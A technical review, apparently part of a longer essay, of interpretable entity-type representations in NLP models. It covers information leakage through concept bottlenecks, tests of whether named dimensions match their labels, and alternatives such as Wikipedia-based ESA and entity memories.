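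The matrix lacks full column rank only if some change in h leaves all 68,304 scores exactly the same, which is very unlikely for a matrix trained from random starting values. Anyone can check the rank on the released model.

Onoe and Durrett note in a footnote that all the scores come from the d numbers in h, so the entities occupy only a d-dimensional part of the space of possible scores. They add that a different model could avoid this "low-rankness". Garcia-Olano and colleagues remark that their type layer is too large to be a "bottleneck" in the usual sense. The derivation makes this precise by showing that a decoder given t has access to as much information as one given h.

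If a person edits the layer by lowering "disease" from 0.98 to 0, the other three types still determine (2, −1). A decoder could in principle use them to recover the original vector, and the edit would then have no effect. ItsIRL's decoder evidently doesn't do this consistently, because edits changed many of its answers, but such recovery may be one reason why lowering types left most errors in place.

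### What gets lost in practice

Recovering the vector exactly requires exact numbers. If a program prints the toy values to two decimals, "disease" becomes 0.98, its score becomes 3.89, and the recovered vector is (1.95, −0.97), which is still close. But rounding to two decimals also turns every value below 0.005 into 0, which has no finite score. For the BIOSSES sentence pairs, only about 34 types had values above 0.01, which gives too few equations to determine 768 unknowns.

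The computer stores these numbers much more precisely. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits even for very small values, so the scores of unlikely types can still be recovered. Values close to 1 lose more information, since any score above about 17 gives a value that rounds to exactly 1, but this affects few types, and the others are enough to recover h. Rounding would cause large errors only if some direction in h barely affected any type, because recovering that direction would magnify the rounding errors.

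The decoder is probably a bigger limit. The formula takes a logarithm of every value, while ItsIRL's decoder starts by projecting the type vector down to a smaller one, so the decoder can only approximate the inverse, even after pre-training.

A small experiment by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, suggests that a sigmoid can make it harder for a later network to read information beyond the concepts. They trained one network to sort points into three groups, which served as the concepts, and a second network to predict a different label from the first one's three outputs. The second network's accuracy was 95.9% with unrestricted outputs and 89.5% when the outputs went through a sigmoid. The correct group labels allowed only 74.5%, so the second network was using information beyond the concepts in both cases.

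### How small values add up

A person inspecting a prediction would probably read only the eight or so types that score above 0.1, but the decoder also receives the scores of the other 68,296. If the eight average 0.5 and the others each score 0.0001, the eight add up to 4 and the others to about 6.8.

The decoder can learn to subtract a constant background, so the small values matter only if they change from one mention to another. Suppose 10,000 types rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003. If the decoder gives each a weight of 1, their sum rises by 2, as much as if four types had gone from 0 to 0.5. If the weights were +1 and −1 chosen at random, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would typically move by only about 0.02. But the decoder can learn weights that add up the changes, because all the scores depend on the same 768 numbers and so thousands of types rise and fall together.

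Nobody has reported the values that would show whether this happens in ItsIRL. The published counts give only the number of types above 0.01. The rest could typically be at 0.001 or at 0.000001, and at the lower value even 68,000 of them would add up to less than 0.1.

### Evidence of leakage

A named dimension leaks when it carries information beyond what its name says. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can make a concept useful for an unrelated task. They took a set of handwritten digits without any fours or fives and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct value of both was always 0. They then froze this network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, when it should have done no better than guessing. The probabilities depend on how much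 an image resembles a four or a five, so they carry some information about the digit's shape.

ItsIRL's training follows the same order, which doesn't remove the extra information that was already in the type values.

Concepts can leak even if they mean nothing at all. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and treated the side on which an image fell as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones:

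| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless concepts were enough to achieve most of that accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the 100 Wikipedia categories in Bidusa and Markovitch's concept layer. A type inventory has hundreds of times as many dimensions.

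Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each dimension for predicting its concept but does not discourage it from encoding other things. They tested this on computer-generated scenes where the task was to recognise an object's shape and the named concepts left out the colours of the floor and walls. The concept layer of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about these colours, beyond what the concepts themselves revealed. It also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was no help with the task.

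For text, the most useful measurements come from Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compare a concept's predicted value ĉⱼ with its correct value cⱼ and ask how much more the prediction reveals about the answer y:

leakageⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing a value reduces that uncertainty. A leakage of 0.2 therefore means that the predicted concept reveals extra information worth 20% of the total uncertainty. On AG News, where a model sorts news texts by topic, they obtained these results with the smaller of two CLIP encoders:

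| Training | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 90.6% | none to measure |
| Concepts and topics together | 91.0% | 0.212 |
| Together, with a temporary side channel | 91.0% | 0.244 |
| Separately, using correct concepts | 86.6% | 0.028 |
| Together, with a penalty on leakage | 90.6% | 0.005 |

The methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each remedy. The paper reports a leakage of 0.922 for separate training with the larger encoder. This contradicts its statement that separate training consistently leaked less than the two unpenalised methods, so the figure may be a misprint.

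This measure would probably miss the leakage that matters most in a type layer, because it assesses one concept at a time. Each of the 68,304 types could carry almost no extra information while all of them together determine h. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more suitable test, which compares the F1 scores of two classifiers, one trained on sets of predicted concepts and the other on the correct ones. To run this test on ItsIRL, somebody would first have to label the Cancer Genetics mentions with correct types.

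The results would also depend on the classifier. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with artificial data in which the choice of classifier affected how stable the measurements were, and leakage depended strongly on the number of features and concepts.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.0017 for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts.

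### The case for allowing it

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a model that uses only named concepts will make avoidable errors if those concepts don't cover everything the task requires. A separately trained bottleneck model with only 22 concepts identified birds correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled dimensions reached 73.3%, and it predicted the named concepts about as accurately.

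The second model also responded well to corrections. During training, its label predictor received the correct concept values in place of the predicted ones, so it learned to use the named dimensions when a person sets them. On average, 4.3 of each species' five most heavily weighted dimensions were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 without this extra training.

The argument applies to medicine too, because no type inventory will cover everything a task might need. But the comparison of the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and the 26-point gain suggests that the unlabelled dimensions decide many of the answers. The bird model also keeps the extra information in separate dimensions, so a user can see that part of the answer has no explanation, whereas ItsIRL may spread it over tiny values with names like "wine regions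 of South Africa".

### Remedies and what they cost

Turning every value into a yes or a no is a simple way to stop the decoder from using small values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two artificial datasets whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Accuracy was still high with probabilities but fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should have.

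Passing on only yes-or-no concepts can also discard useful information on realistic tasks. Almudévar and colleagues tested two designs that do this, which identified 75.5% and 73.5% of the birds, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, the two designs identified 68.9% and 62.3%, compared with 73.8%. In a type layer, a cut-off at 0.5 would erase the difference between an uncertain score of 0.55 and a confident 0.95.

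Keeping only the k highest values would preserve this difference. With k set to 8, the decoder would receive about as many types as a person is willing to read. It could still pick up information unrelated to the names, because there are about 2¹¹³ ways to choose 8 types from 68,304, and the Cancer Genetics task has only 16 classes. But the reader would at least see everything the decoder receives.

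*Caption Bottleneck Models* achieves something similar by giving the classifier only written captions, so a person can read its whole input. The paper calls this free of leakage by construction, which is slightly overstated, because a classifier can learn from the captioner's wording habits as well as from the captions' meaning.

Engineers could instead train the decoder on correct types, with exactly 0 for every type that doesn't apply, so that it couldn't learn from tiny values. On AG News, a model trained separately in this way scored four points below the model without concepts. For ItsIRL, this approach would also require type labels for the task's 10,935 training mentions, and the decoder wouldn't receive the encoder's mistakes as input until the model was in use.

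Penalties work on the encoder. Almudévar and colleagues train the model so that each dimension zⱼ is predictable from its concept alone, since a dimension that the concept fully determines can't contain anything else. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty comes down to the squared distance from a fixed target:

L = L_task + β L_concepts + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − mⱼ)²

The target mⱼ is 3 if the concept applies and −3 if it doesn't, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. On the computer-generated scenes, a weak penalty reduced leakage about floor and wall colours from 18.1% to 2.5% without lowering accuracy. A medium penalty reduced leakage to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 100% to 32.2%. On the birds, even a strong penalty reduced leakage from just 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell by four points.

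Almudévar and colleagues argue that such losses aren't a defect, because they show that the model no longer relies on information outside its concepts. That is a fair description of the model, but an accuracy of 32% is too low to be useful to someone who needs to recognise shapes. Moreau and colleagues' penalty barely reduced performance on AG News, perhaps because their concepts covered the topics well.

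For a type layer, this method would need a target score much lower than −3 for types that don't apply. A score of −3 corresponds to a value of about 0.05, which would add up to more than 3,000 over the whole inventory. Even with a lower target score, the layer couldn't meet every target exactly, because it computes all 68,304 scores from only 768 numbers.

The remaining option is to put the extra information in a declared side channel, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model. Steerling-8B also has one, which Madsen and colleagues kept because removing it sharply lowered performance. But adding unlabelled dimensions doesn't automatically stop the named ones from carrying extra information. When Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three independent concepts unnamed and gave the model a spare dimension for it, the two named dimensions still predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of almost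 0.7 (chance is 0.5). Moreau and colleagues' temporary side channel didn't prevent leakage either. For ItsIRL, a side channel would make sense only with a limit on the types, such as keeping only the eight highest, because otherwise the decoder could still use the small values.

### A test for ItsIRL

Whether ItsIRL's decoder relies on values that a reader wouldn't see is easy to test. For a threshold τ, set every smaller value to zero,

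tⱼ(τ) = tⱼ if tⱼ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

and measure accuracy on the 6,955 Cancer Genetics test mentions as τ rises from 0 through 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 to 0.1. The experiment should also record how many types remain at each step, because the published counts come from BIOSSES and may be different here.

If accuracy stayed near 91.9% up to a threshold of 0.1, the decoder would not need the small values, and a person who read the remaining types would see everything that matters for the answer. A sharp fall would be harder to interpret, because the small values might contain information about the mention, or the decoder might perform poorly on inputs unlike any in its training.

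Two more runs would help to separate these explanations. One would replace each small value with that type's average over the training mentions, which would keep the usual background but remove most of what is specific to the mention. The other would train a new decoder on the thresholded vectors from the start. If the new decoder returned to about 91.9%, engineers could use it in place of the old one, and the model's explanation would be complete with no loss of accuracy. If it levelled off at, say, 85%, then about seven points of ItsIRL's accuracy would come from small values that nobody reads.

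This remaining gap is close to a definition of leakage in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which counts the information that probabilities add about the answer once the yes-or-no values are known. With a threshold in place of yes-or-no values, the corresponding quantity is

I(y; t | t(τ)) = H(y | t(τ)) − H(y | t).

Another useful experiment would do the reverse, removing every value above 0.1 and training a decoder on the rest. Always answering "Gene or gene product" scores 36.2%, so a score well above that would have to come from the small values. The recovery argument suggests the score could be high, because the remaining types would still determine h almost exactly.

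## How can one test whether the dimensions mean what their labels say?

Researchers have checked that type vectors are accurate on average and short enough to read, but they have rarely checked a dimension against its name. Several common tests can't make that comparison. Suppose someone shuffled the type names in a finished model, so that the dimension for "disease" was now named "musical quintets". A test of meaning should give a much worse result for the shuffled model, but accuracy on Cancer Genetics wouldn't change, because neither BIER nor ItsIRL uses the names to find its answer.

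### Predicting known types

The most direct test is typing accuracy, which compares the types a model predicts with the labels of held-out examples. Shuffling the dimensions' names would reduce this accuracy to almost zero. With 60,000 types, Onoe and Durrett report an F1 of 82.0 for mentions in Wikipedia sentences and 74.2 for descriptions of entities. Recall for the mentions was 77.7%, which implies a precision of about 87%. On the hand-labelled UFET data, recall was only 40.5%, so the model missed more than half of the types people had chosen.

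Onoe and Durrett say the score for descriptions is lower because all of those examples were new to the model. The Wikipedia sentences were presumably new too, but many of the entities in them would have appeared elsewhere in the training data.

All these scores are averages, usually taken over mentions rather than types in entity typing. A type that applies to one mention in 100,000 therefore barely affects the result, even if the model always gets it wrong. Calculating a separate F1 for each type would solve this. BIER's test set has 5.6 million mentions, so even a type that rare would have about 56 examples. However, Garcia-Olano and colleagues used typing F1 only to check that training had converged.

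A separate F1 score would still measure agreement with Wikipedia's categories rather than with the facts. A model could score perfectly on "articles containing video clips", but a reader would learn nothing about the entity from that dimension.

### Is a type with a score of 0.8 right 80% of the time?

F1 depends only on whether each value is above a cut-off, so 0.55 and 0.95 may count the same. Calibration is whether the values can be read as probabilities. Onoe and Durrett assumed they can, without testing it.

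The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins by value:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |a_b − v_b|

Bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, v_b is their average value, and a_b is the share of them that are correct. For a type layer, this error would be tiny even if the readable values were poor, because only about eight of BIER's 68,304 types score above 0.1. If all eight were off by 0.5, they would add 8 × 0.5 / 68,304, or about 0.00006, to the error. A fair test would leave out the thousands of values near zero or report each bin separately.

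Missing labels can also make the values too low. Suppose that the training data omit "organ" for three in ten organs, at random. Training then pushes the value for an obvious organ towards 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated against its labels, but 0.7 is too low for something that is certainly an organ. People therefore have to judge whether the predictions are correct. Judging a random sample of 200 predictions with values near 0.8 would give the share of correct ones to within about six percentage points. None of the three type-vector papers reports such a check.

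### Counting the active types

In 2022, Garcia-Olano and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of active types. They called any type above a given threshold "semantically meaningful" at that threshold. Onoe and Durrett similarly observed that only a few tens of types contribute substantially to any one answer.

The number of types assigned to a mention doesn't show whether the labels are accurate, because shuffling the names wouldn't change it. A short list is easier to read, but a useless model that gave every mention the same eight types would also do well on this measure. The count is more useful as a warning sign, as when it jumped from 8 to 780 after end-to-end fine-tuning.

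### Odd types in the class profiles

Another approach is to look at which types are strongest for a whole class of mentions. Garcia-Olano and colleagues did this with their class profiles, which they call positive class prototypes. With the sum running over a class's correctly classified training mentions, the formula is:

v = Σᵢ tᵢ

prototype = (v − min v) / (max v − min v)

Most of the strongest types make sense. Some are very strange:

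| Class | Types one would expect | Odd types |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | neoplasm (0.90), oncology (0.68) | abnormality (behavior) (0.60) |
| Cell | cell (biology) (1.00), human cells (0.20) | elementary particle (0.35), battery (electricity) (0.19) |
| Organism | taxonomy (biology) (1.00), humans (0.94) | postmodernism (0.94), bbc (0.74) |
| Tissue | tissue (biology) (1.00), connective tissue (0.39) | barcode (0.31) |
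| Anatomical system | organ (1.00), nervous system (0.72) | Central African Republic (0.58), musical quintets (0.50) |

These errors could come from the model itself or from false training labels that the model learned correctly. The 2022 paper doesn't investigate which, but it lists each type's position in an inventory ordered by frequency. "Postmodernism" (177) and "bbc" (180) are close to "tool-using mammals" (186), "humans" (187) and "anatomically modern humans" (188). The values of "postmodernism" and the three human types are also identical to three decimal places. When types match this closely, the labelling pipeline probably attached them as a group to the same mentions, in which case the errors come from the labels.

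The same is true of "rtt", the third-strongest type for Simple chemical. It is the fourth most common type in the training data, ahead of "protein", so it almost certainly comes from the data rather than the model. "Prothrombin time" has a value of 0.84 for Organism, possibly because doctors use the abbreviation "PT" for both the blood test and a patient.

In the profile for Anatomical system, "Earache Records", a record label, has a value of 0.48. Both it and "Musical quintets" would fit a Wikipedia page about a band, which the pipeline may have found when it searched for the words of a mention. "Battery (electricity)" is harder to explain. A battery consists of cells, so either the pipeline or the model could have confused the two senses of "cell".

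Anyone could settle such cases by searching the published training data. If the mentions labelled "battery (electricity)" refer to biological cells, the labels are wrong, and the model should be retrained on cleaned labels. If they refer to real batteries, the model has generalised too far from the word "cell" and needs better examples.

The profiles also leave out some information. Rescaling gives the strongest type a value of 1, however weak it was originally. The 0.19 for "battery (electricity)" could mean a low value on every cell or a high value on a few. For Developing anatomical structure, "embryology" has a value of 1.0, the next type has 0.07, and some of the top ten round to zero, so this profile may be based on very few mentions.

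Leaving out misclassified mentions hides the cases where bad types are most likely to have caused errors. Garcia-Olano and colleagues therefore built separate profiles from the misclassified mentions. For cells that the model mistook for cancers, the strongest types were "cancer", "disease" and "neoplasm". This is encouraging because a reader who saw those types would expect the same wrong answer.

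The type layer is frozen, so a profile shows what the encoder puts into the type vector, not how the decoder uses it. For example, "Ingredient" is the strongest or second-strongest type for Simple chemical, Amino acid, Cellular component, and Gene or gene product, so it can do little to distinguish these four classes.

### Asking people

Word intrusion is the best-known human test of readable dimensions, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes it as the de facto standard. To test a dimension of SPINE, Subramanian and colleagues took its four highest-scoring words and added an intruder from the bottom half of its ranking. The intruder also had to be in the top 10% on some other dimension, so that it wouldn't stand out merely by scoring low everywhere. Crowd workers then chose the word that didn't belong, which they would get right one time in five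 by guessing.

The 2024 paper gives a French example with "suffrage", "urne" (ballot box), "législative" (legislative) and "colmatage" (sealing), where "colmatage" is the intruder. People can find the intruder only if the other words have something in common. In a test with 200 dimensions in total, people found the intruder about equally often for SPINE and for the paper's own method.

SPINE's dimensions have no names, so the intrusion test measures only whether a dimension is coherent. A dimension in a type layer could pass the test with a completely wrong name. Suppose the mentions with the highest values on "battery (electricity)" are "stem cells", "T cells", "tumour cells" and "epithelial cells". If "aspirin" were added as the intruder, anyone would spot it, although none of the other mentions refers to a battery.

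In *Word Equations* (2020), participants saw five words, with or without the dimension's label as a hint, and were more accurate with the hint (p = 0.040). A test of a type layer would also need to show some participants a label from a different dimension. If the real label helped no more than the wrong one, it would be a poor description of the dimension.

Madsen and colleagues, the team at Guide Labs that built Steerling-8B, asked people about names more directly. They sampled 100 concepts from their library and found the words most typical of the passages labelled with each concept. They measured this with the lift of a word w for a concept c:

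lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.2% of those passages and 0.001% of all text has a lift of 200.

Nine people saw only these words. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed one concept. The average was 3.52, but 17% of the ratings were 1 or 2, so some lists were mostly noise. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from and never rating their own:

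| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Person | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The distractors in the last two rows serve as shuffled names, and they make the test demanding because they come from related concepts. The machine-made names beat the closer set of distractors by 1.26 points, which is good evidence that they fit the word lists. Their lead over human names is harder to interpret. The people had only the word list, while the language model had named groups of tags taken from real text, so it had different and perhaps better evidence.

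The 34 concepts are also only about 0.1% of the library. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study supports their naming method but doesn't verify each concept's name.

More importantly, none of this evidence comes from Steerling-8B. A separate program labelled the passages, so people would have given the same ratings even if the language model had never been trained. The study shows that the names fit the training labels, but not whether the model's dimensions represent what those labels describe. Madsen and colleagues assess that with an automatic judge instead.

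A small change would turn the study into a test of a type layer. The researchers would choose the mentions using the model's own values rather than the training labels:

lift(w, j) = P(w | tⱼ > 0.5) / P(w)

Raters would then see the real name of type j mixed with the names of similar types. If the typical words for "bbc" were "patient" and "women", the name would get a low rating. With 300 randomly chosen types, the estimated share of acceptable names would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

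### Five conditions for a causal explanation

A dimension can have an accurate label and still not affect the model's answer. Madsen and colleagues therefore define inherent interpretability by five conditions, most of which concern what happens when someone changes a value.

Nativeness requires a model to use the named values to compute its answer, much like the test Gao and colleagues propose. All three type-vector models meet this condition when they compute their answers from the type vector.

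Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If Δ is the actual change in an answer's score and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. A dot product meets this condition exactly. If a mention has 0.88 on "cancer" and a labelled example has 0.5, setting the first value to 0 must lower their similarity by 0.44. ItsIRL has a decoder after the types, so its effects are harder to predict. The editing experiment predicted only which class an edit should favour, and not by how much. A stricter test would make small changes δⱼ to the types, predict the result from the slopes of the score s,

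Δ̂ = Σⱼ (∂s / ∂tⱼ) δⱼ,

and compare it with what the decoder actually does.

An edit is a valid test only if the edited values resemble those the model was trained on. This is hardly a concern for IER (Onoe and Durrett's general model) and BIER, because they use a fixed similarity formula, which is not trained. For ItsIRL, raising the values of all 357 types with "cell" in their names almost certainly produces values unlike those in training. Copying those 357 values from a real mention of a cell would be safer, although their combination with the values of the other types could still be unusual.

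Interpretation requires each dimension's name to describe accurately what the dimension encodes. Madsen and colleagues classify leakage as a failure to meet this requirement, and give the example of a "sports" dimension that also contains hidden information about gender. Someone could predict exactly what happens when that dimension's value changes and still misunderstand what it represents.

Coverage requires the named values to account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, with the remainder stated openly. On paper, the type-vector models reach 100%, but this includes thousands of values that nobody would read. For a dot product between type vectors a and b, a more useful figure is the share that comes from types above a threshold τ:

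C(τ) = Σ_{j: aⱼ ≥ τ} aⱼbⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ

Onoe and Durrett's remark about a few tens of types suggests that this share is high for their model, but they give no figure.

Shuffling the dimensions' names would violate only the interpretation condition, because the other four conditions concern the values alone. A causal test can therefore replace a check of the names only if the names determine the edits. They did in ItsIRL's editing experiment, so it is the best evidence so far that the decoder's behaviour matches the names, although it included no comparison with randomly chosen types.

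### What a random baseline can reveal

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows why such comparisons matter. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that held one part at or near random values. The autoencoders in the main experiments had 73,728 features, close to BIER's 68,304 types.

In one test of interpretability, a language model described a feature from the passages that activate it most, and another model used the description to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. Random guessing would be right half the time. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and a baseline with nearly random feature directions scored 0.88. The goal of a causal test was to change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" by copying feature values from "Tokyo", while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged. The trained autoencoder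 scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the same baseline scored up to 0.78.

This baseline is only partly random. Its directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Training can still change them considerably, because a direction within that limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

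Completely random directions did best at picking out a subject, such as a news topic or a profession, with a single feature. In one comparison, they scored 0.70, the same as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches among the tens of thousands of features. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

They also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. ItsIRL's reconstruction loss could be similarly misleading, because a decoder can rebuild the dense vector well even when the types have the wrong names. The poor recovery of less frequent features is also a reason to test rare types separately.

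One control for a type layer would replace the matrix E with random numbers, adjusted so that about as many dimensions are active, and train a new decoder. Almost any matrix of that size preserves the information in the dense vector, so the random layer might do quite well on Cancer Genetics. If its accuracy came close to ItsIRL's 91.9%, ItsIRL's result would not be evidence that the types themselves are useful.

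The other control is to shuffle the names among types of similar frequency and repeat the naming and editing tests. Type layers have an advantage over sparse autoencoders here because names such as "disease" are set before training, rather than chosen afterward to fit what each feature has learned.

In the table below, "done" also covers conditions that a model meets by design. ItsIRL shares BIER's type layer, so results for that layer apply to both.

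| Test | IER | BIER | ItsIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing accuracy | done | partly done (convergence check) | partly done (same layer) |
| Accuracy of each type | not done | not done | not done |
| Calibration | not done | not done | not done |
| Number of active types | partly done (rough figure) | done | done |
| Class profiles | not done | partly done (rankings for right and wrong answers) | done |
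| Human check of training labels | partly done (UFET only) | partly done (pages, not types) | partly done (same data) |
| Word intrusion or blind rating of names (interpretation) | not done | not done | not done |
| Nativeness | done | done | done |
| Agreement | done | done | partly done (direction only) |
| Validity | done | done | not done |
| Coverage by readable types | partly done (rough figure) | partly done (single example) | not done |
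| Edits based on type names | partly done (11 rules) | not done | partly done (errors only) |
| Random layer or shuffled names | not done | not done | not done |

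## What else can a dimension of a sparse text vector stand for?

A list of entity types is only one possible source of names. In the sentence "Ajax won the match", "Ajax" means a football club, but a warship and a hero of the Trojan War have the same name. The table shows what different kinds of dimension might contribute to a description of this sentence:

| A dimension stands for | Possible example | Source of the name |
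|---|---|---|
| An entity type | "football clubs" | Wikipedia's editors or crowd workers |
| An individual entity | "AFC Ajax" | the title of a Wikipedia page |
| A yes-or-no question | "Does the text describe a sports match?" | a language model |
| Similarity to a sample text | a report of a cup final | the sample text itself |
| A feature that a network found by itself | "the word Ajax" | a language model, after training |

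### Wikipedia articles as dimensions

Using individual entities as dimensions is an older idea than BERT. In *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*, Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2007) described a text by how strongly it relates to each Wikipedia article. Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA) has one dimension per article, and the English Wikipedia had nearly a million articles at the time.

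ESA needs no neural network. It scores word i for article j by counting:

Tᵢⱼ = (1 + log cᵢⱼ) · log(n / nᵢ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the article, n is the number of articles, and nᵢ is the number that contain the word. If the word doesn't occur in the article, the score is 0. The second factor is larger for rarer words. Suppose a word occurs three times in an article and there are a million articles. With natural logarithms, its score is about 14.5 if 1,000 articles contain the word, and about 1.5 if 500,000 do.

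A text's vector is the average of its words' vectors, which helps with ambiguous words. Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2014), in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, give the example "I purchased a mouse and a screen". Suppose "mouse" has the values 0.7 on "Rodent", 0.6 on "Computer" and 0 on "Window", while "screen" has 0, 0.6 and 0.7. Each word alone has its highest value on the wrong meaning, but their average is (0.35, 0.6, 0.35), which is highest on "Computer".

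The values in an ESA vector have a looser meaning than those in a type vector. For the headline "Bernanke takes charge", the most relevant articles include "Federal Reserve", "Inflation" and "Alan Greenspan", Bernanke's predecessor, whom the headline doesn't mention. A high value therefore means only that the text is related to the article. A person can judge whether Bernanke is an economist much more easily than whether 0.4 is the right value for his relation to inflation.

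Gabrilovich and Markovitch compared ESA's similarity scores with human judgements of how closely words or texts are related. The correlation was 0.75 for words and 0.72 for texts, while the best earlier results were 0.56 and 0.60. New entities are easy to add because a new article only requires more word counting. Before that article exists, a text about the entity still gets values from its other words.

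### A memory with one vector per entity

Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Entities as Experts*, put the list of entities inside a language model. Their network has 12 layers, like the base-sized BERT, and a memory between the fourth and fifth. The memory holds a vector of 256 numbers for each of a million Wikipedia entities. The model uses it as follows:

1. The first four layers compute a vector for every piece of the text, and a small classifier marks where each mention begins and ends.
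2. The model joins the vectors of the mention's first and last pieces and projects the result down to 256 numbers. This is the query, q.
3. It computes the dot product of q with every entity's vector eⱼ and keeps the 100 entities with the highest scores.
4. A softmax turns these scores into weights αⱼ that add up to 1.
5. The model adds up the 100 vectors, multiplied by their weights, and adds the result to its own vector at the start of the mention. The other eight layers continue from there.

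In symbols, the memory returns

m = Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · eₖ).

Suppose the query for "Darwin" is (1, 1) and the memory has only two entries, the naturalist with the vector (2, 1) and the Australian city with (−1, 2). Their scores are 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the memory returns about (1.6, 1.1). Unlike the values in a type vector, the weights must sum to 1, so a higher weight for one entity means a lower weight for the other. This is because a mention normally refers to a single entity.

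The names come from Wikipedia's links. When a sentence links "Darwin" to the page on the naturalist, training raises the score of his entry. Only about 12% of the 140 million mentions in the training text have such a link, and for the rest the network has to learn what to retrieve without one. During the same training, Févry and colleagues also hid a fifth of the mentions and had the network fill them in, which encourages it to store useful information in the entities' vectors.

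The model then answered trivia questions without access to any documents. On TriviaQA, it got 43.2% right, compared with 37.7% for a network of almost the same size that used the entity vectors only to choose its final answer. On WebQuestions, the scores were 39.0% and 33.4%. On a second TriviaQA test, the model scored 53.4%, compared with 50.1% for the language model T5, which has 30 times as many parameters. T5 reached 61.6% after extra training on filling in phrases that were likely to be answers. The entity model can answer only with an entity from its list, so it cannot correctly answer about 15% of the TriviaQA questions.

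Supervising the choice of entry turned out to be essential. Févry and colleagues measured how well different versions filled in hidden words from linked mentions:

| Version | Words predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Entity vectors only at the output | 45.0% |
| Memory inside the network, choice not supervised | 46.9% |
| Memory inside the network, choice supervised | 56.9% |

The first version also learned from Wikipedia's links, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. The labels helped when they determined what the network retrieved halfway through its computation. This is encouraging for named representations in general, because tying each entry to a known entity made the model more accurate.

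The list of retrieved entities can also be made short enough for a person to read every name. With only the ten highest-scoring entries, accuracy on TriviaQA was 43.1%, about 0.1 points lower than with 100. With a single entry, it was 40.1%. But the names don't fully explain the answer, because the network adds the memory's output to a vector it already has, so information about the mention can also bypass the memory.

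The chosen entries can still help explain a mistake. One question asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason. The model linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek mythology, which helps explain why it answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson. In a sample of 100 questions, 13 had at least one wrongly linked entity, and the model was considerably less accurate on those.

### Millions of entities or thousands of types?

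An entity memory can be far more precise than a type inventory. Two tennis players of the same nationality and age may have almost identical types, but each can have their own entry in the memory. This precision takes more space, as the memory holds 256 million numbers, about four times as many as the type layer for 60,000 types.

Coverage is the bigger problem. Févry and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't handle entities outside its fixed list. It was also much less accurate when the answer entity occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text, although it did identify the Doctor Who villain "The Master", which occurred only 38 times.

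A drug that regulators approve after training has no entry in the memory. The softmax weights must still add up to 1, so the memory returns a blend of other entities. The blend may be useful if those entities are similar drugs, but all the names are wrong. A type layer can give the new drug high values on "medication" and "enzyme inhibitor" if the sentence supports them, because it learned these types from other drugs. Onoe and Durrett make this argument for types, which they describe as more compact than a list of millions of entities and more flexible with unknown ones.

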